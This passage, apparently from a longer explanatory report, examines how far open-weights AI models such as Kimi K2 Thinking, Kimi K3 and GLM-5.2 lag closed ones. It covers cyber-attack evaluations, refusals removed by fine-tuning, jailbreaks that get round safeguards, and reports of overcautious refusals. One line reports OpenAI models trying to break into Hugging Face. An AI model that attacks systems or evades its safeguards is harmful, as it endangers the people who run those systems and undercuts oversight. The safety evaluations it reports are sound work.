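| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

Moonshot was catching up with older closed models sooner, but the newest ones were further ahead. (The intervals around these scores are wide enough that the trend could be partly noise.)

Epoch AI's average lags are shorter than the figures for Moonshot. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of the best open-weights models since January 2023 at three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it put the average for January to May 2026 at four months and eight points. For the four-month figure, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It used a generous threshold, counting an open-weights model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, so a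 model could count as level even if its estimated score was lower. Requiring a higher estimated score would raise the average to six months, which is closer to the figures for Moonshot.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the second period covers only five months. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in, so a lag is meaningful only when both scores come from the same table. For example, o3's score rose from 144.2 in one table to 147.3 in the other.

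The gap on the Intelligence Index seemed to be narrowing in early 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* reported that the model nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. But GLM-5 scored about seven points below GPT-5.2 on the ECI, and also below Kimi K2.5.

By 30 April, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52, and GPT-5.5, the leading closed model, at 60. The gap between the best open and closed models was therefore 6 points, down from about 13 a year earlier on the same scale. But the index is an average, and the differences were larger on the hardest tests. The three open-weights models scored between 4% and 12% on CritPt's physics research problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, they scored 43% to 46%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

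When version 4.1 of the index replaced version 4.0 in June, Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 44 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 52 to 44. GPT-5.5 seems to have lost much less, since Artificial Analysis later described a model that scored 57 as comparable to it. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 therefore grew from six points to roughly thirteen, though neither model had changed. The narrow gap in April seems partly due to which tests version 4.0 included.

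Estimates of the lag diverged most clearly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used version 4.1 scores to calculate that V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first closed model at its level. That was the smallest lag in the record. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In CAISI's tests on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46%, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

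The long-run trend is disputed for similar reasons. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. Both show DeepSeek closing much of the gap that winter, but their trends differ afterwards. The benchmark comparison is probably the better guide to the later period because it includes private tests and does not depend on one index's choice of tasks, though it relies on judgement about which missing results would have mattered.

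### From Kimi K3 to the current index

Moonshot came close to the top again on 17 July 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had scored 60 in June on the same version of the index. GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis considered comparable to K3, had been out for just under three months, so K3's lag was about as long as K2 Thinking's on version 3.0.

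However, Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, though it had said it planned to. The best open-weights model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 51. On that day, the best Chinese model was three points behind the leader, and the best open-weights model was nine points behind.

K3 was also much bigger than the K2 models, with 2.8 trillion parameters to their one trillion. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, up from $4 for K2.6. Running the index cost an average of $0.94 per task with K3, compared with $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 with GLM-5.2. K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer, rose from 39% to 51%.

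On 27 October, Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index, which relies more heavily on private questions. Evidence from spring suggests that open-weights models do worse on those. If so, the new version should show a wider gap than version 3.0 would have shown for the same models.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 the day after its launch. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Among open-weights models with more than 150 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, all Chinese developers. That ranking uses a separate measure, the Progress Index, so it cannot be combined with Gemini's place on version 5 to give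 a gap in points.

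## What did the result contribute to the dispute over releasing weights?

K2 Thinking's ranking strengthened the economic case for open weights, because anyone could download a model that scored about as well as the top paid services. It added little to the argument about whether releasing weights is dangerous, where nearly all the evidence comes from more capable Chinese models released in 2026.

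### Another "DeepSeek moment"?

In January 2025, DeepSeek's open-weights reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% in one day. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, asked on X whether K2 Thinking was another "DeepSeek moment", according to TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5*. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, called the model "a challenge to the entire closed AI economy" on a company podcast. She argued that if the best model in the world has open weights, the centre of AI moves from secret models to shared ones. K2 Thinking wasn't the best model, even on the Intelligence Index. But she also said that companies could now run top-tier reasoning in-house at much lower cost, and a model only has to be nearly the best for that. Her colleague Aaron Baughman wanted a third party to assess the model.

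Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that if a free model nearly matches the paid ones on benchmarks, closed laboratories have to justify their prices with something other than benchmark scores. This argument depends more directly on the November ranking than any other in the dispute. He thought the leading American companies were safe because they have products, customers and computing capacity, and he noted that Chinese laboratories lacked feedback on how people commonly use their models. He expected the Chinese companies' share of revenue to grow but stay far below half.

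Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, pointed out that Nvidia's shares did not plunge as they had after R1's release, and that shares of Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, fell for unrelated reasons. The market reaction is weak evidence about the model, since investors may already have expected cheap Chinese models.

### Downloads and use

CAISI found that in the month after its release, K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss had been in their first months.

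Downloads are a poor measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and a hobbyist can download one and never run it. K2 Thinking was also too large for most home computers, whereas OpenAI offered a small version of gpt-oss. The comparison with R1 is fairer because the full R1 was also too large for an ordinary computer.

Figures for hosted use are scarce. According to Wing's *Kimi* (2026), an investor's analysis, American laboratories' models accounted for about 30% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter in July 2026, down from about 70% a year earlier. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, so its customers can switch easily and are probably more sensitive to price than most. The drop suggests that open-weights models were taking business from American laboratories, but it doesn't show how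 much of it went to K2 Thinking.

The best-documented adopters used Chinese models other than K2 Thinking. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025, before K2 Thinking came out, that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb later told congressional investigators it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. These models helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this kind of use doesn't appear in sales figures either.

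The rush of customers to Moonshot's own service came with Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. Three days after the announcement, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### The case for release and the case against

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the main benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and pay only for computing. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own.

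Users of open-weights models also keep access whatever the developer or its government does. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case in which users of closed models lost access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it temporarily disabled both models for all customers.

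The argument from competition is more contested. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weights models "inherently decelerationist" in a post that Lambert discusses in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Ball's reasoning is that strong free models cut the profits of closed laboratories, which then have less to invest in the next model. Lambert agrees that this slows progress at the frontier but, unlike Ball, welcomes it, because it spreads power more widely and gives society more time to adapt.

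The case for continued access rests on the fact that nobody can withdraw a released model from its users. The case against release starts from the same fact, because those users may include criminals. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and repair safeguards that fail. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, this costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

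Moonshot does not appear to have published any safety tests with K2 Thinking. Its launch results covered reasoning, general knowledge, web search and coding. When users complained in the company's question-and-answer session on Reddit that the model was too cautious, co-founder Zhou Xinyu replied that it was hard to reduce unnecessary filtering while keeping the model safe, according to TMTPost. CAISI's evaluation covered capabilities and censorship but not safeguards. The evidence on how well such models resist misuse therefore comes from K2 Thinking's successors and rivals.

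### How soon does a dangerous capability become public?

The central risk argument is about timing. A closed model acquires a dangerous skill, its developer restricts access, and some months later an open-weights model has the same skill without the restrictions:

date of free availability ≈ date of the first closed model with the skill + lag

In the dispute over releasing weights, the lag between open and closed models has to be measured on the dangerous skill itself. K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index but was far behind it on CAISI's cybersecurity tests, so its ranking did not mean that GPT-5's hacking skills were now free to download.

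In 2026, AISI measured the cyber lag by comparing models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weights models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

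Kimi K3 was better at these tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. The US score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other figures below are from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

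| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks in which the attack could run any code it liked, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

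The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on, so the comparison overstates how much more help a criminal can get from a closed model than from K3.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company considered too dangerous for general release, is a test of the timing argument. It appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open-weights model would appear between August and November. In spring, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he didn't expect such a model that year, because Chinese laboratories were short of resources. But in September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weights model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees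 concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the report came from a competitor of Z.ai and covered one kind of task. Epoch AI's broader measure puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. But by either assessment, Lambert's forecast was at best narrowly right.

An open-weights model can also do damage without matching the best closed one. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate when open models will gain a given skill, but the harm depends on what a model can do to the software people are running at the time.

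### Do the safeguards hold?

GLM-5.2 refuses some harmful requests, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It turned down most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI set without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results are for the model as Z.ai released it, and someone running their own copy could remove the refusals altogether.

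SaferAI, a non-profit, got similar results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed models aren't secure either. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the models' developers can at least repair the weaknesses that testers find.

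A developer can also wait before releasing weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Waiting gives defenders more time, but the model is just as hard to control once its weights are released.

### Replies to the risk argument

Defenders can use open-weights models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help fight them off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most targets.

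Hardware is another obstacle, though a limited one. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, and few individuals own machines that can hold a model of a trillion parameters or more. But anyone can rent such machines or pay a hosting company. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hosting companies might notice and block an attacker, so the hardware requirement limits unmonitored use more than use in general. Smaller models are also catching up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

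Lambert replies that people have exaggerated the danger. In July 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm at that point, though he acknowledged that he had few public evaluations to rely on. He expects later models to be more dangerous and considers it very safe for closed models to stay several months ahead. AISI also treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare.

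Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Hackers breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, using a tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The case shows that attackers use open-weights models but doesn't establish that they need them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions militants in Nigeria who were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive says that open models may carry a higher risk but suggests safety tests for all powerful models.

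### Censorship and distillation

Some objections to K2 Thinking are about its Chinese origin. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. On average, they agreed with about 26% in Chinese, close to the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The House committees argue that a company adopting a model also adopts its developers' priorities. CAISI's results support this for political questions in Chinese, but much less for customer service in English. Because the weights are open, users can try to train the bias out.

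The more serious accusation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American laboratories forbid competitors to distil theirs. The committees named Moonshot among other companies when they opened their investigation in April 2026, citing concern about unauthorised distillation (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their November report, they say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot specifically of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

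The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results fit this accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up general skills but few hacking skills. But K2 Thinking already had the same profile in November 2025, months before Fable 5 came out. Moonshot could have distilled an earlier Claude model or trained its own models less on security tasks.

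Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3. He points to Moonshot's changes to the model's design, which the company says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. If that figure is right, Moonshot did much of the work itself, but the figure does not show where the training examples came from. Neither Kratsios's accusation nor Lambert's reply is about K2 Thinking.

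### What the United States did

By late 2026, the US government was discouraging the use of Chinese models without banning them. In 2025, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed companies. The White House had considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October 2026, the government had not put any laboratory on the list over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to distil, for example by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation.

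Z.ai was already on the Entity List, and its case suggests that a listing does little once weights are public. CAISI itself downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. Chips are easier to control, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

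In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The November report by the two House committees recommends an American open-weights programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). These measures are still proposals. K2 Thinking's lead over gpt-oss-120b supports the committees' finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weights model, but by late 2026 newer Chinese models were stronger evidence for it.

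In July, 25 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

Lambert opposes restrictions partly on security grounds. If the United States cut off access to Chinese models, he argues, attackers abroad would still have them, while American defenders would be left with closed models that refuse many security tasks. He adds that restrictions would slow research and the spread of useful applications, and might lead people to think the danger had passed when it had only been delayed. This is a good argument against a general ban, but it is weaker against the committees' narrower proposal, which would leave private security researchers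 free to use the models.
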